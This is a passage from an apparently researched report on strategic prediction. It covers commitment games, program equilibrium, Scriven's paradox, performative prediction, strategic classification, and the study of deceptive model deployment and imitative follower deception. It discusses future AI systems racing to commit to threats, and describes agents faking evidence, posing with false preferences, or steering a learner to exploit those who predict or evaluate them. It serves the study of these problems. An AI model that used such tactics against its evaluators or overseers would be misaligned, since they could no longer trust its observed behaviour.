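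A leader can run into the same trouble if the follower can observe the leader's choice accurately but has to give something up to do so. Morgan and Várdy's *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013) shows that in many standard games, having to give up a small amount to look leaves both sides with the payoffs they would get if the follower couldn't look at all. A follower who is already sure of the leader's choice won't give up anything to see it. The leader knows she won't look, and so has no reason to consider how she would react to a different choice.

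Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer think such results are fragile because they require the follower to be absolutely certain of something she hasn't seen. In practice she will usually have some doubt about the leader's aims or good sense, so she has reason to look and to take what she finds seriously. Morgan and Várdy likewise found that commitment regains its value if players are not perfectly rational. The laboratory results support this view, at least for simple games that people can practise. A leader's influence seems to depend on a little uncertainty about him. In the trust game, Bobble's occasional defections make it worthwhile for Alice to check.

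### Knowing the odds but not the choice

In the trust game, Alice learns exactly what the AI will do, not just how likely it is to cooperate. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) finds that learning only the odds can undo the gains from trust.

In a trust game with slightly different payoffs, Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob, who acts through a robot. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob each gain $20,000. If it defects, it steals her $100,000. Alice can pay $2,000 to learn the probability that it will cooperate.

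Suppose Bob plans to use a robot that always cooperates. He could replace it with one that cooperates 99% of the time, and Alice would still lend him the money after examining it. By the same reasoning, he can keep lowering the probability to 5/6, or about 83%, where she expects to gain nothing by lending. He can go below 85%, the lowest probability at which she could recover the $2,000 she paid for the examination, because she has already spent that money when she decides whether to lend. At 5/6 the examination costs her $2,000 and earns her nothing, so she doesn't buy it. Without it they are back in the original game, and she walks out.

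In the commitment game, the leader gains from being able to randomise. If he can commit to a probability and the follower can observe it for free, he will play left just under a third of the time. She still replies with up, and his payoff rises from 2 to almost 2.33. Bob can also randomise, but this doesn't help him because Alice can decline to buy the information. He would be better off if he could use only robots that never randomise.

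Alice may recover some of the gains if she can trust Bob partially. Suppose a safer arrangement gives each of them $10,000 if the robot cooperates and lets it steal only $25,000 if it defects. Alice then prefers full trust only if the robot cooperates at least 88.2% of the time. Below that she switches to the safer arrangement, which is worse for Bob, so he has a reason not to let the rate fall below 88.2%. At that rate, full trust is worth about $5,900 to her, more than the examination costs.

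In equilibrium, both sides again randomise. Bob sends the 88.2% robot 92% of the time and otherwise sends one that always defects. Alice examines the robot 31% of the time and otherwise trusts it partially without looking. She expects to gain about $3,400 and Bob about $17,200. As before, how often Bob sends the robot that always defects is proportional to the cost of the examination.

Learning only the odds of each choice, rather than the choice itself, can help when cooperation depends on privacy. The startup founder would learn only that her partner picks his password at random from 456,976 possibilities. That wouldn't help her steal his money, so he can safely accept her offer. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues prove that in some games of this kind, both players do better with this weaker form of prediction than with the stronger one.

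### When both sides can read each other

So far only one side has been able to predict the other. Suppose instead that each player submits a computer program to play for them, and that each program can read the other's code before acting. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz called an equilibrium of this game a program equilibrium, though others had studied the idea since the 1980s.

Players who can read each other's strategies can cooperate even in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. In one version, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. A player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, both cooperate. If one of them submits anything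 else, the other's program defects, so neither gains by changing.

This program fails easily, because two people with the same intentions might format their code differently. A more flexible program could run the other one and copy what it does. But if both do this, each has to run a copy of the other running a copy of itself, and the calculation never ends, much like the reasoning of Holmes and Moriarty. The programs can avoid this if each cooperates outright with some small probability and otherwise runs the other and copies its choice. Eventually one of the nested copies cooperates without running the other program, and every program above it then cooperates too.

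In Chicken, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, the players want different agreements, and the first to make a visible commitment gets the one it wants. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that this advantage can lead to disaster. He is concerned with agents he calls consequentialists, including future AI systems, which choose among their current options without caring whether someone's past bad behaviour produced them. Such an agent gives in to a threat if giving in is now its best option. Others therefore have a reason to commit to threats before it can commit to resisting them, and it has a reason to commit first. An agent that hurries may bind itself before it has thought about what the other side will do, just as two drivers in Chicken will crash if each locks the steering wheel before looking up.

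An anonymous driver in Chicken might try to avoid this by refusing to predict the other driver until he has made his own commitment, since nobody can influence him with a commitment he hasn't seen. A 2025 forum post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), originally relied on this idea. Its author later reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the proposal could stop a small overlap between two sides' commitments from escalating into disaster. This narrower claim seems easier to defend, because if both drivers refuse to look, they avoid being influenced by each other's commitments but have no reason to swerve.

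## The case that a determined opponent cannot be predicted

In the simulation game, a predictor who pays the cost always learns the other side's choice. The philosopher Michael Scriven argued that no predictor can forecast certain opponents, however much she spends, because they can work out her forecast and do something else.

### Doing the opposite

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, calls a person contrapredictive if he values surprising the predictor more than the difference between his best and worst options. A general who can reach a city in a day by the main road or in three weeks over the mountains probably isn't contrapredictive, since he will take the main road even if the enemy expects him there. If the two routes take about the same time, he may well be contrapredictive.

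Suppose such a person, whom later writers call an avoider, knows everything the predictor knows about him and has time to work out what follows from it. She infers from this information that he will go left. He makes the same inference, sees what she expects, and goes right. If she had inferred that he would go right, he would have gone left. Scriven concludes that her information implies either a false forecast or none. Learning more doesn't help her as long as he learns it too. She can predict him correctly with a secret source or an unexplained knack, but only until he finds out about it.

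Forecasting odds instead of a definite choice doesn't solve the forecaster's problem. If she forecasts that her opponent will go left 70% of the time, he can go left 30% of the time. Knowing that he will defy her doesn't help her much either. If there are two roads, an onlooker who knows her forecast and his motive can tell which one he will take, but if there are ten, the onlooker can rule out only one.

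Scriven argues that a person can defy even a predictor who knows everything about him, and supports this with an experiment. Someone guesses aloud whether the person will turn his head left or right, and he turns it the other way. Each guess has an even chance of matching what an all-knowing predictor would have said, so after ten rounds the chance that he has never defied such a predictor's forecast is less than one in a thousand.

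### Who has enough time

The predictor also cannot succeed by working out her forecast and then reversing it, because the avoider copies whatever forecast she ends up with. Lewis and Richardson noted this in their 1966 reply, *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, but they found a different gap in the argument.

If the predictor fails because her computer is too slow, that doesn't show that the avoider is unpredictable in principle. Scriven's argument therefore needs a predictor with enough time to finish her forecast and an avoider with enough time to finish copying it.

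To forecast her opponent, the forecaster has to follow his reasoning, including his attempt to copy hers. To copy her forecast, he has to follow her reasoning about him. Suppose, for illustration, that following a calculation takes more steps than the calculation itself. If he can do a million steps, she can forecast him with two million, but if he can do four million, he can copy that forecast and defy it. Each needs to do more steps than the other, so they can't both succeed.

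Lewis and Richardson call the missing assumption the Compatibility Premise, the claim that there is some pair of amounts of calculation, one for each side, at which both sides finish. They see no reason to accept it, and they think the strange conclusion it leads to is a good reason to reject it.

The premise that two opponents could both do enough calculation against each other is easy to confuse with two harmless statements: that for any given avoider, some predictor could do enough, and that for any given predictor, some avoider could. The premise doesn't follow from these statements, just as two numbers can't each be larger than the other even though every number has a larger one.

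Without the premise, the result depends on who can calculate more. If the predictor finishes her calculation and her opponent doesn't finish his, he never learns her forecast and it comes true. If she doesn't finish, she has to guess. In a footnote, Lewis and Richardson compare this to an arms race between two countries.

Scriven could try to rescue the argument by giving the avoider no deadline, so that he can put off his choice until he has finished calculating, but then the predictor could also have unlimited time. If either of them finished, the other could eventually finish too, and the Compatibility Premise would be true. If the premise is false, both calculate forever, and Lewis and Richardson don't accept that anyone could do that even in principle.

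They concede that for any predictor there could be an avoider who defeats her. But Scriven wanted a single avoider who could defeat every predictor, and his argument doesn't provide one.

### Showing the forecast to the opponent

Such an avoider is easy to build if the predictor has to show it the forecast. Dorst's *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* describes a device with a red light and a green light. Someone feeds it a forecast of which light it will turn on, and it turns on the other one. The device needs almost no computing power, yet no predictor can give it a correct forecast.

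Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, express this as an equation. Let P be the forecast and A the action, each either 0 or 1. The forecast is correct if P = A, but the device does the opposite of the forecast, so A = not-P. A correct forecast would therefore require P = not-P, which has no solution, however much the forecaster knows or however fast it works.

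They think this also answers Lewis and Richardson. A predictor might succeed by calculating until the last instant, when the avoider can no longer react, but that would hardly count as predicting. If she has to deliver her forecast at a fixed point that leaves him time to respond, how fast she calculates doesn't matter.

The device's behavior is still fully determined, however. Suppose the predictor answers "red" whenever she can't find a forecast that would come true. An observer outside their world who knew all the facts could foresee that she will say "red" and that the device will turn on the green light. She can foresee this too, but if she says "green", the device will turn on the red light. Rummens and Cuypers conclude that a deterministic world is predictable from outside, but not always by someone inside it, because her forecast affects what happens. In their view, the facts do imply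 a correct forecast, contrary to what Scriven inferred, but she can't give it without making it false.

*The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens, 2022) notes that a predictor can hold the correct forecast in her memory as long as she doesn't reveal it. The device defeats every predictor only because the rules make her reveal her forecast to it. In a contest, she has no reason to reveal it to her opponent.

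A forecaster may still reveal a forecast by acting on it. Scriven gives the example of an insurer who looks at a man's accident record and refuses to cover his car. The man can tell that the insurer expects him to have an accident, so he may drive more carefully and never have it. A general who moves his reserves to the road where he expects an attack takes a similar risk, because enemy scouts may see them marching.

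Victor Gijsbers has argued that the paradox comes from the nature of computation and has nothing to do with where the predictor stands. His argument, which Takács recounts in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, relies on Alan Turing's proof of the halting problem, which showed that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that used it to predict whether the second program would stop, then did the opposite, so the prediction would always be wrong.

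Gijsbers thinks a predictor outside the world is in the same position if she uses a procedure that something inside the world could carry out, because an avoider could run the same procedure and do the opposite of what it predicts. Rummens replies that in some clear examples of the paradox everything remains decidable. He accepts that Gijsbers's own example is technically correct, but thinks it is too artificial for us to learn much from it about how people deal with each other.

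The halting problem adds little to the case for unpredictability when a contest has a deadline. Turing's proof concerns programs that might run forever, whereas an opponent who must choose by noon can do only a limited amount of calculation. If a predictor knows his program and its inputs, and has a fast enough computer, she can run the whole calculation before he does. Prediction then depends on who has more time, which is the question Lewis and Richardson raised.

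### When a published forecast can come true

Some forecasts, such as election polls and economic projections, are meant to be public. A public forecast is self-defeating if people's reactions make it false, and self-fulfilling if they make it true. For example, a bank may fail only because depositors heard that it would and rushed to withdraw their money.

Can a forecaster allow for these reactions and still be right? Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, argued in 1954 that this is often possible. *Performative Prediction* (2023) sets out their reasoning. Let R(x) be the outcome that follows if the forecaster publishes x. A published forecast comes true if

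x = R(x),

so the forecaster needs a number that the reaction leaves unchanged, which mathematicians call a fixed point.

Suppose a candidate's supporters grow complacent when she looks strong, so her share of the vote is 70% minus a quarter of the published forecast. If a pollster publishes 60%, she loses 15 points and gets 55%. If he publishes 56%, she loses 14 points and gets 56%, as forecast.

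Simon used a drawing to show that some forecast must be correct if R is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. The drawing is a square with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, both running from 0 to 100%. The forecast is correct wherever it equals the outcome, which is along the diagonal from bottom left to top right. The curve of outcomes starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, at or below it. If the curve has no gaps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. Grunberg and Modigliani used a more general result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, to cover several quantities at once.

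The condition fails for a contrarian who can only say yes or no. He says the opposite of whatever is forecast, so the drawing has two isolated points, neither on the diagonal. Percentage forecasts don't help if he says no whenever the forecast chance of yes is at least 50% and yes otherwise, because the outcome then jumps from one extreme to the other at 50% without touching the diagonal.

If he instead gradually lowers his chance of saying yes from 100% to 0% as the forecast rises from 0% to 100%, the drawing has a fixed point again. If the chance falls at a constant rate, the fixed point is at 50%. The theorem guarantees the matcher a true forecast, but that forecast may not be useful, since a 50% forecast doesn't help her win at matching pennies.

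A crowd of contrarians can be easier to forecast than a single contrarian. Suppose each driver avoids the main road if the forecast share of drivers using it exceeds his own limit, and these limits are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. A forecast of 80% leaves only 20% of drivers on the road, but a forecast of 50% comes true. Each driver either uses the road or avoids it, but drivers switch at different forecast levels, so the share using the road changes smoothly with the forecast.

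If many people switch at the same point, the total jumps. Scriven thought elections could work this way, because the forecast winner changes at 50%. Suppose a candidate has 52% support, but will lose 5 points if the forecast shows her winning. Any forecast above 50% then leaves her with 47%, and any other forecast leaves her with 52%, so no forecast is correct. If she would lose only 1 point, a forecast of 51% comes true. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), Richard Henshel thought reactions in social life are so rarely continuous that the theorem hardly ever applies.

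Even if a correct forecast exists, the forecaster has to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that finding it in Grunberg and Modigliani's model requires knowing how people react, including how far they believe the forecast. This knowledge is less important in his own model, where people learn from their forecasting errors. If a correct private forecast is possible and enough people do the opposite of what they expect others to do, a public forecast can be correct even if the forecaster doesn't know how many believe it. If everyone copies what they expect others to do, as in a bank run, a fully trusted forecaster can make a correct public forecast even where no correct private forecast is possible.

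Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, also found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in well-behaved economies, unless it uses only a very narrow class of data. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) drops the continuity assumption and uses calibration as its standard, which in its simplest form means that events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. A forecaster who always gives a 50% chance to something that happens half the time is therefore calibrated, even though the forecasts don't distinguish one case from another. Forecasts that influence outcomes can meet even a demanding version of this standard, but they can do so while having the largest possible average error, measured after people have reacted.

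### Why rational players keep mispredicting each other

Scriven's avoider wants to defy the predictor for its own sake. Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved in 2001 that prediction can also fail when two players care only about their own payoffs. Their paper, *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, begins with a version of matching pennies played once a day for prizes.

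| | He plays heads | He plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| She plays heads | He buys her an ice cream cone | She buys him a Coke |
| She plays tails | She buys him a bag of chips | He buys her a milkshake |

If the prize were always a dollar, this would be ordinary matching pennies, and each player could predict that the other would choose by tossing a fair coin. With these prizes, neither player knows how much the other likes milkshakes or minds paying for them.

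Suppose he has alternated between tails and heads for ten days, and tails is next. She expects tails, so she plays tails. But if he predicts her well, he expects this and plays heads, which makes her forecast wrong. As in ordinary matching pennies, two definite forecasts can't both be right. Both can predict well only if at least one of them randomises and the other knows the approximate odds.

A rational player randomises only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to him. Suppose he values the Coke at 1.2 and the chips at 0.8, and buying her either prize costs him 1. If he expects her to play heads with probability p, heads is worth

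0.8(1 − p) − p = 0.8 − 1.8p

to him, and tails is worth

1.2p − (1 − p) = 2.2p − 1.

These are equal only at p = 0.45. If he puts the chance at 46%, he will play tails for certain.

His forecast would be exactly 45% only by an extraordinary coincidence. He bases it on the rounds so far and the beliefs he started with, and he can't infer her tastes from his own taste for Coke. After ten rounds there are about a million possible histories of play, so there are at most about a million forecasts he could have made. But his tastes could have put his point of indifference anywhere in a continuous range. If his tastes were drawn at random from that range, the probability that any of those forecasts exactly matches the point is zero. The same is true for her. So neither randomises, and every day at least one of them mispredicts the other.

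This version of the argument, which Foster and Young credit to earlier work by James Jordan, applies to players who think only about the current round. Players who care about the future might accept a loss today to teach or mislead the other, so the general proof is longer. Suppose both had learned to predict well. Each could be sure of averaging close to zero by tossing a coin, and neither could expect much more, since one's gain is nearly the other's loss. But if she were almost certain to play tails, he would foresee it and win nearly the whole stake. So both would have to randomise round after round, which again requires exact indifference, and that has probability zero.

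The theorem covers zero-sum games between two players in which every equilibrium uses all the strategies, with small random changes to the payoffs. These changes are drawn once, before play begins, and each player sees only their own. The players are perfectly rational and learn only from each other's visible actions. They can begin with any beliefs and learn by any method. They must value later rounds less than earlier ones, but the difference can be of any size. With probability 1, at least one player never learns to predict the other, in the sense that their average error in forecasting the odds of the other's actions never settles to zero. Their play also does not come close to equilibrium.

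The theorem doesn't protect the predicted side. One player may predict well while the other keeps failing, and the theorem doesn't determine which. It also doesn't apply to a predictor who sees more than past actions because she has a spy or a copy of her opponent's program. And it assumes perfect rationality. It wouldn't apply to a player who tossed a coin whenever heads and tails were worth nearly the same to him, and he would lose very little by doing so.

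An outside observer may also find regularities that the players can't use. In fictitious play, each player in a game of matching pennies counts how often the other has played heads, treats that frequency as a forecast, and plays the best response to it. The long-run frequencies of heads and tails approach those of the equilibrium, even though the players keep misjudging each other from round to round.

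Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had reached a more hopeful conclusion in 1993. In their model, each player begins with a belief about the other's strategy for the whole repeated game and updates it by the rules of probability. They proved that rational players will learn to predict each other if each one's initial belief contains a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives a positive probability, however small, to the strategy the other is actually using.

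John Nachbar objected that this condition may be very hard to meet. Suppose, in the game with prizes, that each player thinks the other has some fixed probability of playing heads and tries to estimate it. If one player has seen six heads in ten rounds, she might put it at about 58%. Unless that estimate leaves her indifferent between heads and tails, she then plays one of them for certain. Her strategy is therefore to switch between certain heads and certain tails as her estimate changes, but the other player considered only fixed probabilities possible. Her beliefs leave out his strategy in the same way. Each of them assumes that the other isn't doing the same kind of reasoning.

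Allowing more complicated strategies doesn't easily solve this, because a player with richer beliefs will usually respond in ways that the other player's beliefs leave out. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem still holds, but together with Foster and Young's it implies that in the games Foster and Young studied, at least one player's beliefs almost always lack the grain of truth.

The players can do better if they all act on one public forecast instead of making their own. In *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, Kakade and Foster describe a calibrated method for making such forecasts. Over time, the players' combinations of choices approach a mixture of equilibria, and the forecasts are often close to an equilibrium. In ordinary matching pennies, a forecast close to equilibrium would give neither player an advantage.

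### Tossing a coin instead

A player who only wants to limit what a predictor can gain can randomise, without copying her calculations or learning anything about her. If he has n equally good options and picks one at random, her chance of guessing it is 1/n. Lewis and Richardson treat this as separate from Scriven's paradox, because randomising makes a person only as unpredictable as the coin he tosses. He also has to randomise properly, which is harder to do in his head.

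Randomising guarantees him only the value of the game, which for Holmes was −40, and only if the predictor can't see how the coin lands. He also gives up whatever he could have won by outguessing her. Scriven calculated this loss. If surprising her is worth u, randomising over n options earns him u(1 − 1/n) on average, while copying her forecast and defying it earns u every time, a difference of u/n. In matching pennies, surprising her turns a loss of 1 into a gain of 1, so u is 2 and outguessing her earns 1 more per round than tossing a coin. With ten options, the same surprise earns only 0.2 more than choosing at random, so he has less reason to try to outguess her.

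He may also overestimate her. Suppose he has alternated between left and right and last went left. He assumes that she has noticed the pattern and expects him to go right, so he goes left again. But she hasn't noticed the pattern and expects him to repeat his last move, so she predicts him correctly. If he had tossed a coin, he would have surprised her half the time.

Scriven thought that the predicted side would often discover such mistakes once the predictor acted on her forecasts, and that it could then correct its picture of what she knows or choose at random. He therefore advised a predictor with a secret source to save it for a very large gain.

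The predicted side can also give itself more options. In Scriven's example, the Soviet Union can attack New York or Los Angeles with hydrogen bombs. If the United States puts all its antimissile missiles around one city, it has a 75% chance of stopping an attack there, but if it divides them, it has only a 5% chance at either city. Against an attacker who picks a city at random, the United States does best by defending one, which stops the attack 37.5% of the time. If the attacker adds three more cities to the list, this falls to 15%. The attacker's chance of success rises from 62.5% to 85%, but some of its attacks now fall on smaller cities. If both sides choose evenly among the five, the longer list helps the attacker only if the five cities are worth, on average, at least 74% as much to it as the original two.

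## The case that the predicted side will falsify the evidence

A forecast is only as good as the observations behind it, and in most contests the predicted side produces those observations. A side that cannot randomise well or outthink the predictor may still be able to give the predictor false evidence.

### Signals and indices

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis sorted the evidence that governments have about each other into signals and indices. A signal is a statement or action whose meaning rests on a shared understanding, such as a diplomatic note promising to support an ally. A government that means to break the promise can send the same note just as easily, so the note alone proves little. An index is evidence that the observer believes is tied to the other side's real abilities or intentions. An intercepted private message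 is an index, because the sender apparently didn't know that the observer would read it.

An index convinces observers only because they think it is hard to fake, and they may be wrong. The more they rely on it, the more the other side can gain by faking it, since faking evidence that nobody believes gains nothing. For example, if a government discovers that a rival reads its private messages and trusts them more than its public statements, the government has good reason to lie in the private messages.

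Statistical forecasts have the same weakness. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that admits children from homes with many books because such children tend to do well. Parents can respond by filling an attic with books that nobody reads. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people have a reason to aim at it. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) describes how adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to underreport owning one by 16% in a follow-up survey, to appear poorer.

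### Strategic classification

Hardt and colleagues model such cases as a game between a predictor and the person she judges. She publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people according to their features, such as a credit score or the number of books at home. A person with features x can then move to other features x′ at a cost c(x, x′). If V(x′) is what the rule's decision about x′ is worth to him, he chooses the x′ that maximises

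V(x′) − c(x, x′).

The predictor and her opponent play a Stackelberg game, in which she acts first and he responds. She wants to judge him by his true features, x, but sees only x′, the features he presents. If he is indifferent between changing his features and leaving them alone, he leaves them alone.

Suppose a lender wants to approve applicants whose true score is at least 600, and announces a cut-off of 600. Approval is worth 5 to an applicant. He can raise his score by 10 points at a cost of 1, perhaps by moving debts between accounts, without becoming more likely to repay. He gains by adding fewer than 50 points if that gets him approved, so everyone with a true score above 550 reaches 600, and the lender approves many people she meant to refuse.

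She can respond by moving the cut-off to 650. Only applicants with a true score of about 600 or more will then find the cut-off worth reaching, so she approves only the people she wanted. But honest applicants with true scores between 600 and 650 must now pay to reach the cut-off for a loan they already deserved. An applicant with a true score of 610, for example, spends 4 to get a loan worth 5.

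If there is one applicant at each point on the scale, the results are roughly these:

| Cut-off | Unqualified applicants approved | Spent by unqualified applicants | Spent by qualified applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 50 | 125 | 0 |
| 625 | 25 | 94 | 31 |
| 650 | 0 | 0 | 125 |

Applicants spend 125 in total at every cut-off, because the spending always comes from those in the 50 points just below it. Raising the cut-off shifts this spending from people who are faking to people who are qualified. Each further increase also makes qualified applicants spend more for every unqualified applicant it keeps out. Moving from 600 to 625 keeps out half of the unqualified applicants, while the qualified ones spend only a quarter of what they would at 650.

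In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2019), Smitha Milli and colleagues found that when a predictor makes her rule more accurate against gaming, she generally increases the burden on people who deserved a favourable decision anyway. This burden can fall hardest on already disadvantaged groups. In the lending example, suppose that 10 points cost some applicants 2 instead of 1. These applicants can add only 25 points to their scores, so with a cut-off at 650 the lender turns away those with true scores between 600 and 625, although she would like to lend to them.

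This argument depends on the applicant changing only how he appears to the evaluator. If studying is the easiest way to pass an exam, the examiner may be happy for students to aim for the mark.

A lender that uses one score only has to move a cut-off, but when it uses many features, finding the best rule can be too hard for any computer. Hardt and colleagues proved that, for some kinds of cost, no fast method can always find a rule close to the best one unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the more modest aim of finding a rule that no small change would improve.

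Fast methods exist for simpler costs, as when going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on data about spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, using a rough model of what it would cost spammers to disguise themselves. The method outperformed a standard classifier even when there was only a small amount of gaming.

### Secrecy and retraining

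A lender can also keep her rule secret, but applicants may work it out from her decisions. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites a news report about a fraudster who spent several months studying which loans a phone-based lender approved. He used 30 SIM cards to generate data, then took $30,000 in one day and vanished.

Lenders therefore often combine secrecy with retraining, which means refitting the model to recent data once people have changed their behaviour. In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues called the general problem performative prediction. It arises when a predictor's model affects the data she later uses to judge it. They call a model stable if it is the best fit to the behaviour it causes, so that retraining leaves it unchanged. This is the fixed point that Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani used for public forecasts, applied to a whole model.

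*Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2026) gives a lending example, to which this report adds hypothetical numbers. Without any influence from the lender's forecasts, 70% of one group of borrowers and 30% of another repay their loans. A group's repayment rate rises by 1 point for every 10 points the lender's forecast for it is above 50%, and falls by 1 point for every 10 points the forecast is below 50%, perhaps because a good forecast brings easier terms.

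If the lender forecasts 70% for the better group, 72% repay. She retrains and forecasts 72%, and 72.2% repay. With more retraining, the process soon settles at about 72.22%, where forecast and behaviour agree. It settles because a change in the forecast moves repayment by only a tenth as much. Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that retraining settles if people react weakly enough to changes in the model, compared with how sharply the predictor's errors grow as she moves away from the best fit.

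Another model can predict better than a stable one. Suppose repayment counts as 1 and default as 0, and the lender's error is the average squared difference between forecast and result. Forecasting 50% for everyone gives an error of 0.25, and the stable forecasts give 0.2006. If she instead forecasts 75% and 25%, the true repayment rates become 72.5% and 27.5%. Her forecasts are slightly off, but they push the two groups' rates further apart, which makes each borrower easier to predict and lowers her error to 0.2. Retraining would never lead her to these forecasts, because it fits the latest data as if her own model had no effect on them.

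Retraining may also never produce a stable model. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a case in which three behaviours help predict how much a person should receive. The most informative behaviour is also the easiest to fake, and half the people can fake ten times as easily as the rest. A standard model has an average squared error of 0.25 on the original data and about 4,200 once people respond to it. Retraining nearly removes the faked behaviour from the model, but people then fake the other two, and the error is still about 1,500. Because nobody now fakes the first behaviour, it looks informative again, so the next retraining restores it and the error returns to 4,200. The cycle continues even though every version fits its own training data well.

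Björkegren and colleagues chose these numbers to show how badly a prediction rule can fail. A rule that accounted for faking from the start had an error of about 7, both before and after people responded to it.

### Showing one rule and using another

The predictor can falsify evidence too. A bank might publish a simple credit model for customers to consult but use a different one to make its decisions. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues work out what the bank could gain by choosing both models in its own interest.

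In the lending example, the lender could publish forecasts of 100% for the better group and 0% for the other. If borrowers react to these as they would to honest forecasts, the groups' repayment rates become 75% and 25%. The lender privately uses these correct figures, and her error drops to 0.1875, compared with 0.2 for the best model she could use openly. Her error falls because the false forecasts make borrowers behave more predictably.

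Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues prove that a predictor who can publish one model and use another never does worse than one who can't, since she could always publish the model she uses. They also show that, under standard assumptions, she does strictly better whenever her best open model isn't stable. The difference between the two models limits how much she can gain, so a regulator who forced them to be similar would limit what she could gain by deception.

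An institution's fear of being caught might also restrain its deception. To test this, they add a penalty for the difference between the published model and the one actually used, representing the customers or reputation the institution might lose. In their experiments, including one on real credit records with simulated reactions, a penalty large enough to restrain deception also reduces performance. They infer that an institution left to set its own penalty would choose a small one. This shows that institutions have a motive for such deception, but not how many practise it. It also assumes that people keep believing the published model, though customers who compared their results with it might stop.

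### Posing as someone else

If a predictor learns from her opponent's choices, he can act as if he had different aims until she adapts to those aims. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019), by Jiarui Gan and colleagues, studies this tactic against a leader who infers the follower's payoffs from his responses, then commits to the strategy that would be best against someone with those payoffs.

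Suppose a ranger divides her time between a northern and a southern waterhole. A poacher knows how she divides it, but not where she will be on a given day. She loses 10 from a successful raid at either waterhole. He gains 3 from a successful raid in the north and 1 from one in the south, and he gets nothing if she is there. If she knew his payoffs, she would spend just under 75% of her time in the north. He would still raid the north, because his average gain would be slightly above 0.75 there and slightly below 0.75 in the south. She would lose about 2.5 a raid on average.

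But she has to discover his preferences by trying different schedules. If he always raids the less guarded waterhole while she does this, she will conclude that he values them equally and divide her time evenly. He then raids the north and succeeds half the time, which doubles his average to 1.5 and her losses to 5. Nothing he has done reveals his real preference, because someone who valued the waterholes equally might also choose the north when both were equally guarded.

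Keeping up the pose hurts the poacher while the ranger is learning, because he sometimes has to raid the south when he would gain more in the north. The ranger can also hold her average loss to 5 against any poacher by dividing her time evenly, so no pose he keeps up consistently can raise her average loss above that. Georgios Birmpas, Gan and colleagues showed in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) that a follower who knows what the leader wants and how she learns can always compute a pose that is at least nearly the best for him, even if he has infinitely many to choose from.

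### Steering a learner

Some learners just favour whichever choice has worked best so far, without trying to work out what an opponent wants. Yuan Deng, Jon Schneider and Balasubramanian Sivan showed in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) that an opponent can steer them too. A learner has no regret if, over many rounds, she does about as well as she would have by sticking to the best single choice. Many standard learning methods guarantee this.

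The following game shows how he can exploit her anyway. Each cell gives her payoff first.

| | He plays heads | He plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| She bets on heads | 1, 0 | −2, 0 |
| She sits out | 0, −3 | 0, 2 |
| She bets on tails | −1, −1 | 1, −1 |

He wants her to sit out while he plays tails. He can't achieve this by committing to fixed odds that she knows. She will sit out only if he plays heads between half and two-thirds of the time, and at those odds he loses on average. His best commitment is to play mostly heads, so that she bets on heads and he earns 0.

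Now suppose that in each round she makes the choice that would have earned her the most so far. He plays heads for 100 rounds. She bets on heads and wins 100, while he gets nothing. Then he switches to tails. She keeps betting on heads for about 50 rounds, until losing 2 a round has wiped out the 100 she won. For the next 50 rounds she sits out, because the early run of heads still counts against betting on tails. He earns 2 in each of those rounds, or 100 altogether.

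She earned 0 over the 200 rounds. She would also have earned 0 by always sitting out or always betting on tails, and she would have lost 100 by always betting on heads. So she has no regret, even though he made 100 from a game in which no fixed odds would have earned him anything.

Most no-regret methods are less abrupt than this, but many react similarly to the accumulated record. Deng, Schneider and Sivan proved that an opponent can earn at least about as much against any no-regret learner as he could as a Stackelberg leader, and sometimes more against learners that react to the record in this way.

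She can protect herself by checking each of her choices separately. In the 50 rounds when she sat out, betting on tails would have earned her 50. Theorists call this swap regret. A learner who also eliminates it limits him to about what he could earn as a Stackelberg leader.

### Giving less weight to what is easily faked

Faking does the most damage when some people are better at it than others. If every applicant added 50 points to his score, the lender could subtract 50 and lose no information. But if some add 50 and others only 25, a score of 650 might belong to someone with a true score of 600 or 625. The economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik call this muddled information. In later work they argue that a predictor should commit to giving such evidence less weight than it seems to deserve, because people fake less when they gain less from it.

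A small example shows how this works. Suppose applicants' true quality varies with a variance of 1, and the lender's forecast is a constant plus w times the score she sees. Each applicant inflates his score by w times his talent for faking, so he fakes more when the score counts for more. This talent also has a variance of 1, and it has nothing to do with quality. If she sets the constant to correct for average faking, her average squared error is

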